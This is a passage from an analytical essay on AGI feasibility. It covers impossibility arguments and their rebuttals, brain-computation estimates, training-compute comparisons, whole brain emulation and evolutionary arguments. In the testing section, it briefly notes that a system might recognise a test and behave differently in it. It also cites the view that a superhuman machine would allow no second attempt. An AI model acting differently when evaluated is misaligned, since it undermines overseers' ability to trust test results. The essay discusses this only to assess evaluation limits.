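That answer makes the dispute partly empirical. If OpenAI trained GPT-8 roughly as it trained earlier models, and GPT-8 passed, OpenAI would have built a general intelligence without the philosophical advance that Deutsch thinks is necessary. Even if he is right, AGI could be close. He wrote in 2012 that only a single idea might be missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues more generally that needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself put AGI far in the future.

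### Complex systems and mathematical models

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, reach a much stronger conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that AGI is impossible, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their premises roughly as follows:

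1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which takes a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.

They use "complex system" to mean one whose behaviour depends on a long history, not just the last step or two. Such a system is also non-ergodic, meaning that averages over its past behaviour lose information about what it will do next. Turbulent fluids are among their simplest examples. They add that even an approximate model will fail, because its predictions move away from reality exponentially fast.

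William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university, replies that "cannot" could mean either that we don't know any mathematics that can model complex systems or that no such mathematics is possible. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second, and they compare their claim to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, which surveys current methods and cites Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities who ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. He points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

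The claim that a builder must emulate the brain is even weaker. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the steps by which a system gets its results, from simulation, which only has to get the same results. AGI needs at most simulation. It doesn't need to match the results of any particular brain, since people vary and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. The previous section's account of gradient descent also counts against the claim, because the people who train a language model don't start from a model of the brain, so the difficulty of modeling the brain doesn't stop them.

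Exponential error makes it hard to predict exactly what a system will do. For example, suppose we repeatedly replace a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Two starting values that differ by a millionth will give unrelated sequences after about 20 steps, because the gap roughly doubles each time. Yet both sequences will typically spend about a third of their time below 0.25. A simulation can therefore fail to predict a particular sequence and still have the same long-run statistics. Similarly, a machine that takes part in a conversation only has to say something a competent person might say, which doesn't require predicting what a particular person would have said.

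Landgrebe and Smith could object that language, unlike this sequence, isn't ergodic. They argue that because meanings shift and every conversation has its own history, there is no distribution from which to sample adequate training data. They thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that responds appropriately to any conversation as a whole. In July 2023, Rapaport observed that ChatGPT arguably already responded this way, although he denied that it understood what it produced. People also learn to talk from a limited sample of conversations in a changing world, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why a machine can't learn from the same kind of evidence.

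Rapaport also points out that Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers don't have. Every model leaves things out. A balloonist, for example, wouldn't fly any better by tracking every atom of gas. Rapaport thinks a mind has to leave things out in order to act at all.

Rapaport replies that the book shows at most the limits of some current techniques. He compares its argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. He also thinks that statistical learning alone might well fall short, and that builders might have to combine it with hand-written reasoning systems.

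### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a computer could in principle do it. But they offer a proof that no one could find the right program by machine learning. They conclude that anything AI companies build within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind, and is at best a decoy.

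Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real company. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each a pair (s, b) of a situation and what a person did in it. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Situations are strings of n binary digits. B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

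Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn at random from the distribution, D. On the right, |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose each situation has two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and ε(n) is 1/n. For situations of 10,000 digits, the program would need to be right only 50.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method needn't succeed every time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

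Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They prove that it is intractable by connecting it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which starts with pairs (x, y) drawn from an unknown distribution, where x is a string of n digits and y is a single digit. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

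The proof then assumes that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that always solves AI-by-Learning, which she uses to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. She treats each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, runs her method several times, and tests the resulting programs on new pairs. If a perfect program exists, her method will probably find one that does noticeably better than chance. If none exists, no program her method returns can do noticeably better than chance. She can therefore tell which case she is in from the best test score. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is assumed to be impossible, so her method can't exist.

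Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the argument in the last paragraph works only if Dr. Ingenia's method succeeds on the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The method must therefore work for every distribution that a computer can sample in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

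Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which computers have done since 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than a given level.

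A similar gap between the general problem and particular cases exists throughout computer science. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but in 2006 a team found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points. That case had structure the solver could exploit. Human behaviour has a lot of structure too. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people who write English mostly write grammatical sentences.

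Examples of unlearnable human behaviour don't by themselves repair the proof. A person can encrypt a message with pen and paper using a secret random key. Without the key, neither people nor machines could learn to predict the result, and a machine doesn't need to in order to be generally intelligent. If the data include the person's working, or the code for the method they followed, the task may become easy. Guerzhoy thinks a successful repair would have to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that its hard parts matter. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Convolutional networks, for example, have a bias that suits photographs. He argues that this proof fails to show AGI is infeasible, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it is feasible.

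Van Rooij and colleagues expect their conclusion to seem odd to anyone who has used recent AI. They reply that these systems look human-like only in undemanding tests, are wrong in exponentially many situations, and miss even the theorem's low standard. But that standard is based on situations drawn at random from D, so rare situations count for little. If n binary digits describe a situation, there are 2^n possible situations, and a program could fail in exponentially many of them while being right 99% of the time. Language models also predict human writing far better than chance. Chinchilla typically assigned a probability of about 14% to the correct next token, out of tens of thousands of possible tokens. Text is only part of human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to language specifically.

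### Whether the proof would rule out brains

The theorem concerns the work of finding a program, not of running one, so it doesn't imply that brains are impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues say that it holds even if everything the brain computes is easy to compute. Similarly, a combination lock takes a moment to open if you know the number, but finding the number takes a long time.

But evolution found the program for human intelligence with a finite population, in a finite time, and without any examples of human behaviour to learn from. If the theorem showed that every feasible search must fail, it would be hard to explain why we exist. Its defenders could reply that evolution used an astronomical amount of resources, as the theorem predicts. That may be true, but the theorem can't support it, because it describes how the work grows with n for the worst distribution and gives no figure for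 the work needed to produce one species.

Children are a harder case for the theorem, because they do something very close to AI-by-Learning. A child sees how people behave in different situations, hears perhaps tens of millions of words, and within a few years behaves in human-like ways far more often than chance. Children can do this because they come with biases that suit human language and behaviour, not because they have a general solution to the problem, which can't exist if the theorem is right.

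Van Rooij and colleagues could say that evolution had already done the hard part by supplying those biases, and they may well be right. But then the difficulty of AGI depends on how hard it is to find good enough biases, and on whether more data and computation can make up for worse ones. Neither can be determined from the theorem, so it provides no upper bound and no useful lower bound on the difficulty.

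### Theory for prediction and control

Someone who can build a machine without a theory may still need a theory to predict what the machine will do. This claim is weaker than the others, and the history of engineering supports it better. Kevin Kelly asks in The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence* whether today's language models get 1% or 90% of the intelligence that is physically possible from their chips, and nobody knows. With a theory, a company could find out whether an approach was close to optimal before spending $100 million on a training run.

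Kelly compares AI with the steam engine. Engineers learned from the theory of heat that an engine's power comes from a difference in temperature, not from high temperature alone. In its modern form, the theory limits an engine's efficiency to 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 30°C (303 K) can turn at most about 19% of its heat into work. Newcomen's engines converted around 1%. Someone who knew both figures could see that engines could be much improved, and that hotter steam under higher pressure would raise the limit. AI builders have no such limit to compare their systems with.

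Even a complete theory wouldn't predict everything a system does. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, understood every principle it used, but they couldn't predict its next move without running it. Otherwise, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They did know that it would only ever play chess, and that each move would serve the purpose they had written into the program. For safety, this kind of prediction matters most. In the Communications of the ACM article, Thomas Dietterich says that AI has some theory of what intelligence is and of how to design it, but lacks a theory of what would let such a system survive and keep working amid dangers its designers didn't foresee.

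Testing is the obvious substitute for theory. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its makers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. To show that it fails less than once in a million times, they need about 3 million tests. These figures assume that real use resembles the tests, so they are of little use for a system that can recognise a test and behave differently in it, or for situations that nobody thought to include. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) describe an urgent need for better measurement tools for this sort of evaluation.

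People trust many things they can't explain. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, and scientists still don't fully agree on how they cause unconsciousness. Doctors learned safe doses from experience, some of it fatal. That approach works when mistakes harm a limited number of people and others can learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think a machine much more capable than people would not allow a second attempt. Much of the disagreement about whether control requires theory is about whether experience will reveal faults while they are still small and correctable, or whether the first serious fault will be fatal.

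### Whether such a theory is on its way

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a "chemistry" of intelligence is possible, although nobody is close to having one. They point out that Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of his day, was wrong when he said in 1903 that biologists were coming back to a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. They also think intelligence has too much regularity to be a collection of unrelated tricks. Brains that evolved when people were chipping handaxes went on to design nuclear reactors, so evolution can't have provided a separate part for each invention.

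They also see regularity in individual people. Some people with amnesia repeatedly tell the same joke in the same words, which suggests that a stable process in the brain produces it. Finally, they argue that scientists already understand part of the subject. For example, the Solomonoff prior gives an exact meaning to the idea that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. It bases a hypothesis's probability on the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and each extra binary digit halves that probability.

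The handaxe argument is the best of these. It shows that many achievements depend on some common ability, but not that this ability has a short description. A very large collection of learned skills, passed on and improved over thousands of generations, could also have taken people from handaxes to reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a model like ChatGPT may have no short and complete description, because the same behaviour could have a thousand separate causes inside it. They compare it to a burning log. We understand what fire is and can control it, but nobody can predict which splinter will become the first ember to float away.

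Theorists of deep learning have begun to produce results that builders use. A learning rate that works well for a small network normally works badly for a much wider one, so finding good settings for large models takes a lot of computing. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out mathematically how to adjust the random starting weights and the learning rates as a network gets wider so that the best settings stay the same. In 2022 they tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computing as the training. This is the kind of guidance that Adriano Barra wanted. Builders can use it to train a network efficiently, but not to predict what the network will learn.

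More ambitious theories are at an early stage. Kelly describes a small group of scientists who want to found a science of intelligence. One of its conveners, the Berkeley neuroscientist Jacob Yates, sees promise in work that connects the physics of heat and randomness with the mathematics of inference. A successful theory might give the amount of energy and data that each unit of learning requires. Physicists are taking an interest too. *Morning of Theoretical Physics* (Lee, 2026) describes an alumni seminar at Oxford's Rudolf Peierls Centre for Theoretical Physics on how AI works, why it works and whether people can control it.

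Interpretability researchers start from the other end and try to work out what the weights of a trained model do. They have managed this thoroughly for some very small networks. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means that it starts again from 0 after reaching 112, like a clock with 113 hours. The network represented each number as angles on several circles and combined the angles with formulas from trigonometry, such as

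cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

No one had put this method into the network. The researchers confirmed their account by removing the parts they had identified, which made the network fail. A similar attempt to explain Adrian Thompson's circuit failed, so evolved or trained designs differ in how well people can understand them.

Large language models are much harder to reverse-engineer. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that their team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models because progress had been disappointing. They chose to work more directly on particular safety problems and to judge their methods by measurable results.

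DeepMind's change of plan is evidence that a full theory of these models won't arrive soon, at least from one of the best-equipped groups working on it. Partial understanding can still be useful, as thermometers were before anyone had a theory of heat. The lack of a full theory doesn't make AGI harder to build, but it could delay AGI if developers or governments decide not to build or release a system they can't understand well enough to control. The length of the delay would then depend on how much risk they accept as well as on how hard that understanding is to reach.

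## What the brain bounds: the computation a mind needs

An adult human brain does the full range of human cognitive work with about 1.4 kilograms of tissue and about 20 watts of power, so general intelligence doesn't physically require more mass or power than that. Using the brain to set an upper bound on the computer that AGI needs means converting neural activity into an equivalent number of arithmetic operations.

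The most careful attempt at an estimate is Carlsmith's 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. He is a philosopher by training, not a neuroscientist, and he warned that his way of finding experts may have favoured those sympathetic to low figures.

His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the task to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is made of steel. An engineer could work out how many bricks would match the strength of that steel, and might conclude that 100,000 would be enough. The minimum could be far lower, because the engineer can't learn from one bridge how efficient bridges can be. Evolution had to build brains out of living cells, keep them small and energy-efficient, and modify old designs instead of starting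 again. A designed machine doesn't have those limits, so it might need less computation than an estimate based on the brain suggests.

### Four ways to count

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron sends an electrical spike down a branching fibre. At each synapse, where a branch meets another neuron, the spike can release chemicals that affect whether the second neuron fires. A brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 floating-point operations for each gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

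The same total works out to between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The upper figure is enough for a more detailed model of a neuron than Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary. He thinks the range plausibly covers learning too, though he is less sure of that. Brains also use slower chemical signals, cells other than neurons and local electric fields. He accepts that these may matter to thought but doubts that they add much to the total, since each is slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant than ordinary spikes.

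The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can roughly do and scales up the computation to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations a second would match the retina, assuming it detects edges and motion. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second. But the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling those up by the same factors gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

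Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second, roughly the rate at which people recognise them. His middle case assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that people use between 0.01% and 0.1% of their brain's capacity to recognise pictures. That gives an estimate of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls his inputs "very made-up", and other assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

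The limit method uses the brain's energy supply. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature that is about 3×10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts would allow at most about 7×10^21 erasures a second. If every FLOP erased one bit, this would also be the limit in FLOP/s. Assuming 8-bit operations lowers it to about 10^21, and assuming present-day multiplication circuits lowers it to about 10^19. But a brain needn't work in steps that resemble FLOPs, and in theory a computation can erase very few bits. Carlsmith thinks matching a brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than these figures, but he doesn't regard them as a strict limit.

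The communication method compares how fast information moves in the brain and in computers. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 spikes cross synapses each second. Supercomputers tend to have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each network connection they can send information across per second, so the group arrived at 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. The researcher Paul Christiano compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100, a graphics chip, and his comparison would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

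He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. The overlap between the methods' ranges is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mechanistic and communication estimates both begin by counting spikes at synapses. If spikes are the wrong thing to count, both estimates fail. "More likely than not" also leaves a substantial chance that 10^15 is too little.

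Hardware that fast is now common. Nvidia's H100, which AI companies have bought in very large numbers, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic they use. But it has only 80 gigabytes of memory, and storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 such chips. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths in a brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

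### Thirty years of learning

A newborn's brain can't do an adult's work, so a fairer measure includes the computation it performs while it learns. Thirty years is about 9.5×10^8 seconds, which rounds to 10^9:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

That is small by the standards of current training runs. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that training took 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4.6×10^26 for xAI's Grok 3. It also estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists is Grok 4, at about 5×10^26. Grok 4 already held first place in September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), and companies often keep newer figures to themselves. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure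 of nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 6×10^23 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1×10^25 | 21 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6×10^26 | 460 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | nearly 1,000 |

A company can compete without matching the largest training runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, cites a statement in Kaplan's post that Anthropic's frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and often considerably less. Another user replied that Anthropic's biggest models could have used more, given the word "mostly". Even 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime.

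The comparison holds even if the estimate for the brain is fairly far off. If a brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, thirty years comes to 10^26 FLOP, which several runs have exceeded. A human lifetime would take more computation than the largest run in the table only if the brain needed more than about 10^18 FLOP/s.

None of these models learned as a person does. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in thirty years. Chinchilla's training data contained about a trillion words, roughly 3,000 times as many. People also take in a great deal through their senses, but those who are blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence, so the volume of visual data can't explain the difference.

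Ajeya Cotra gave the lifetime figure a weight of only 5% in her forecast of AI timelines. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes disputes her reasons. Cotra had argued that rich companies could already afford a training run of that size in 2019, and would have done one if it worked. Byrnes replies that nobody can run an algorithm that hasn't been discovered. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from deep learning, which people can understand but haven't found yet.

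Cotra's evidence counts against the idea that existing methods would produce a human-like learner with 10^24 FLOP, and the table makes that case much stronger than it was in 2019. Some method would still do it, because the brain uses one. So if Carlsmith's central figure is right, builders of a machine that learns like a person lack the algorithm rather than the raw computation, and the bound doesn't help them find it. Computation may still limit the search, since researchers have to test their ideas.

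Byrnes and Cotra also disagreed about how much extra computation a machine would need. Cotra multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to use more energy than their natural counterparts. That would bring the total to 10^27 FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Byrnes thinks this counts the same inefficiency twice, because the conversion from neurons to FLOP already accounts for it. By his rough figures, a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain.

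Byrnes expects the right factor to be well below one, once programmers have had a few years to improve the code. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take vastly longer to get the answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Likewise, running the line of Python that does the crustacean ganglion's job takes far less computation than simulating its neurons. On his assumptions, Byrnes gives a better than 25% chance that industrial-scale training would follow within ten years of the discovery, at under $10 million a run. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, so he estimates that a run ten times larger would take 140 days on similar hardware, provided the new algorithm can be split among chips equally well.

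### How much design fits in a genome

The size of the human genome also suggests a limit on how long the missing algorithm could be. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 775 megabytes. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that removing repetition would shrink it to about 50 megabytes, and that about half of this concerned the brain. He equated those 25 megabytes with about a million lines of code, an amount that teams of programmers routinely write.

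The fraction of the genome that concerns the brain is a guess, but the argument holds even with all 775 megabytes. Recording one bit for each of 10^14 synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes therefore can't list the connections of an adult brain. They have to supply rules for growing a brain and for learning, and growth and experience then determine the connections. Similarly, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the program that trains such a model is far smaller.

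The biologist P. Z. Myers criticized Kurzweil's argument in 2010. He objected that a genome isn't a program for a brain, because a brain emerges from proteins folding and cells signalling to one another over years of development, and nobody can work out the result from the sequence. Kurzweil answered that he had used the genome to measure how much information the brain's design contains, and wasn't proposing to grow a brain from it.

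That answer is fair but incomplete, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another provably adds at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. For a genome, the translator would be a simulator of chemistry and cell biology, which might be much longer than 25 megabytes and would take an enormous amount of computation to run. A builder who works out the brain's learning rules directly could leave out the simulator, but then the genome's size doesn't guarantee that the rules are short when written as ordinary code. It is still decent evidence that they are, because much of the cell's machinery is common to all animals and keeps cells alive, so it probably contains little that is specific to intelligence.

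A short design can also be very hard to explain, as Thompson's 1,800-bit circuit was, or to find. There are 2^200,000,000 different 25-megabyte files. Knowing that one of them would do the job shows that no longer design is needed, but there are far too many to try one by one.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Whole brain emulation would avoid the search for a working design by copying the brain's. Its advocates propose to scan a brain in enough detail to reproduce it in software, and they expect the copy to think because the original did. This requires a good theory of neurons and synapses, but not a theory of how a hundred billion neurons together produce a mind.

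In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out what emulating a brain would require and divided the work into three stages. In the first, technicians would preserve a brain, slice it extremely thinly and image the slices, probably with electron microscopes. The working resolution was about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest fibres. At that resolution, scanning a 1.4-litre brain would produce about 10^21 points, or a billion terabytes of data at one byte per point.

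The second stage, translation, turns the images into a model. Software traces each neuron through the slices, finds its synapses and estimates from their appearance how strong they are and what they do. The third stage, simulation, runs the model connected to a body and surroundings, real or virtual. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that running the model would take about 10^18 FLOP/s if simple spiking neurons were enough, 10^22 if it had to include the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, and 10^25 if it also had to include the chemistry inside each cell.

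These figures are higher than Carlsmith's because they are for emulating a brain, whereas he estimated what would be enough to do a brain's tasks by any means. An emulation has to reproduce whatever the original's neurons do, including work that a designer could simplify or leave out. Supercomputers passed 10^18 FLOP/s on standard tests in 2022, so hardware has reached the lowest of the three estimates but remains far below the other two.

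Translation has proved harder than the roadmap's stages might suggest. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another, and sometimes not whether the effect is to excite or inhibit. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Signals often travelled differently from what one would predict from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

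Simulations of the fruit fly have done better. In 2024 an international team finished mapping an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation in which every neuron followed the same simple rule. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the ones that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a live fly. In 2025 a team led from the Janelia Research Campus released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings.

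In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. Separate controllers turned the activity of selected neurons into movements, so the copied wiring produced only part of the behaviour. Models like this also lack most of the changes by which a real fly learns.

Work on mammals is at an earlier stage. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times the mapped volume. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, so modellers can check what they infer from the anatomy. Later in 2025, a group from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly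 ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built the model from databases of cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

Emulation is a route to AGI that requires no theory of intelligence, but work on the worm gives little reason to expect it to be quick. The scan has to capture every feature of a neuron that affects behaviour, and the model has to reproduce each one correctly. It is hard to tell which features those are without understanding what a circuit is for. An engineer who wants an intelligent machine rather than a copy of a particular person can get most of them wrong and still succeed.

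### Whether the estimates are too low

Several discoveries suggest that single neurons are more complicated than the mechanistic method assumes. The branches that receive a neuron's inputs, called dendrites, can produce electrical spikes of their own, so one cell may combine its inputs in several stages, like a small neural network. Inside the cell, proteins pass signals to one another and switch genes on and off. Anyone who believes thought depends on all these processes will consider 100 operations per spike far too low.

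Carlsmith cites a 2020 study in which David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed model of one neuron from the cortex. Simulating every neuron in the brain with a network of that kind could take about 10^21 FLOP/s. The experiment shows that such a network can imitate a neuron, but it doesn't rule out a method that needs less computation. Similarly, simulating a pocket calculator takes far more computation than the arithmetic the calculator does.

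Treating every dendrite as a set of filters like those in an image-recognition network also gives about 10^21. Most of that total comes from the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and holds most of the brain's neurons. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much computation general intelligence needs, because a person can think without a cerebellum. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had none. She had learned to walk and speak late and moved unsteadily, but her mental impairment was mild. Her brain had presumably adapted as it grew, but without most of the computation in this estimate.

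The chemistry inside cells is harder to dismiss because so much of it is unknown, but its slowness limits how much computation it can add. Suppose each of 10^15 synapses needed 100 operations per second to track its internal chemistry, on top of the operations needed for its spikes. That would add 10^17 FLOP/s, which equals the top of the mechanistic range. To reach 10^21, each synapse would need a million operations per second, all of which would have to affect what the person thinks or does. A brain has to keep working while its molecules jostle at random, which makes it unlikely that so much detail matters.

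If the critics are right and the true figure is 10^21, thirty years of learning comes to 10^30 FLOP, about a thousand times the largest run in the table. Computation would then be a serious obstacle again, but training runs would grow a thousandfold in a little over four years if companies can sustain the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates.

### Bodies, upbringing and culture

A bound based on the brain alone leaves out some of what produces general intelligence. General intelligence has demonstrably developed in brains that had bodies and grew up in a society that looked after them and taught them. A brain that grew up without a body or other people would not learn to talk, and children who suffer extreme isolation in their early years often never master grammar.

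The missing ingredients are mostly experience, though, and supplying them may not take much computation. People born unable to move or feel most of their body can still grow up to be intelligent, so a mind doesn't need the full human set of limbs and sensations. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes expects that programmers could train a brain-like system on videos, books and virtual environments, with a little practice in the real world at the end. He says he would be wrong if a system could learn only by controlling a robot among people for tens of thousands of hours in sequence. Faster chips wouldn't shorten that training, and thirty thousand hours is nearly three and a half years. Many robots could share the work, but only if the system could combine their separate experiences.

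No individual could invent writing, algebra and chemistry alone. Children learn them from earlier generations, and a machine can learn much of what those generations worked out from the same books. This spares it from repeating the thinking of the roughly 10^11 people who have lived so far, which would take up to about 10^35 FLOP, at up to 10^24 FLOP each. To learn what people pass on only by demonstration, such as how a surgeon judges the tension in a stitch, the machine would need teachers or practice. How much it needed would depend on how efficiently it learned.

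## What evolution says about how hard the search is

The figure of 10^24 FLOP for thirty years of learning applies to a learner that already has a good design. It leaves out the work evolution did to find that design. If we could measure that work, we might get an upper bound on the search as well, provided that evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky.

Chalmers gave the argument two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He reasoned that people should be able to do it much faster because they have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked. He noted that critics could object, for example, that evolution needed a history too complicated for anyone to duplicate, or "an enormous amount of luck". In response, he reworded both premises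 to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and he counted extraordinary luck as a kind of miracle. This makes the second premise safer, but the first now assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. He still thought the first premise was plausible, but he didn't estimate how much luck evolution had needed.

### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom turned this into two separate arguments with the same first two premises:

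1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution managed this, then the task is "non-hard" for a process of that kind.

"Non-hard" means roughly that most planets with life would get there too. The argument from problem difficulty then continues:

3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

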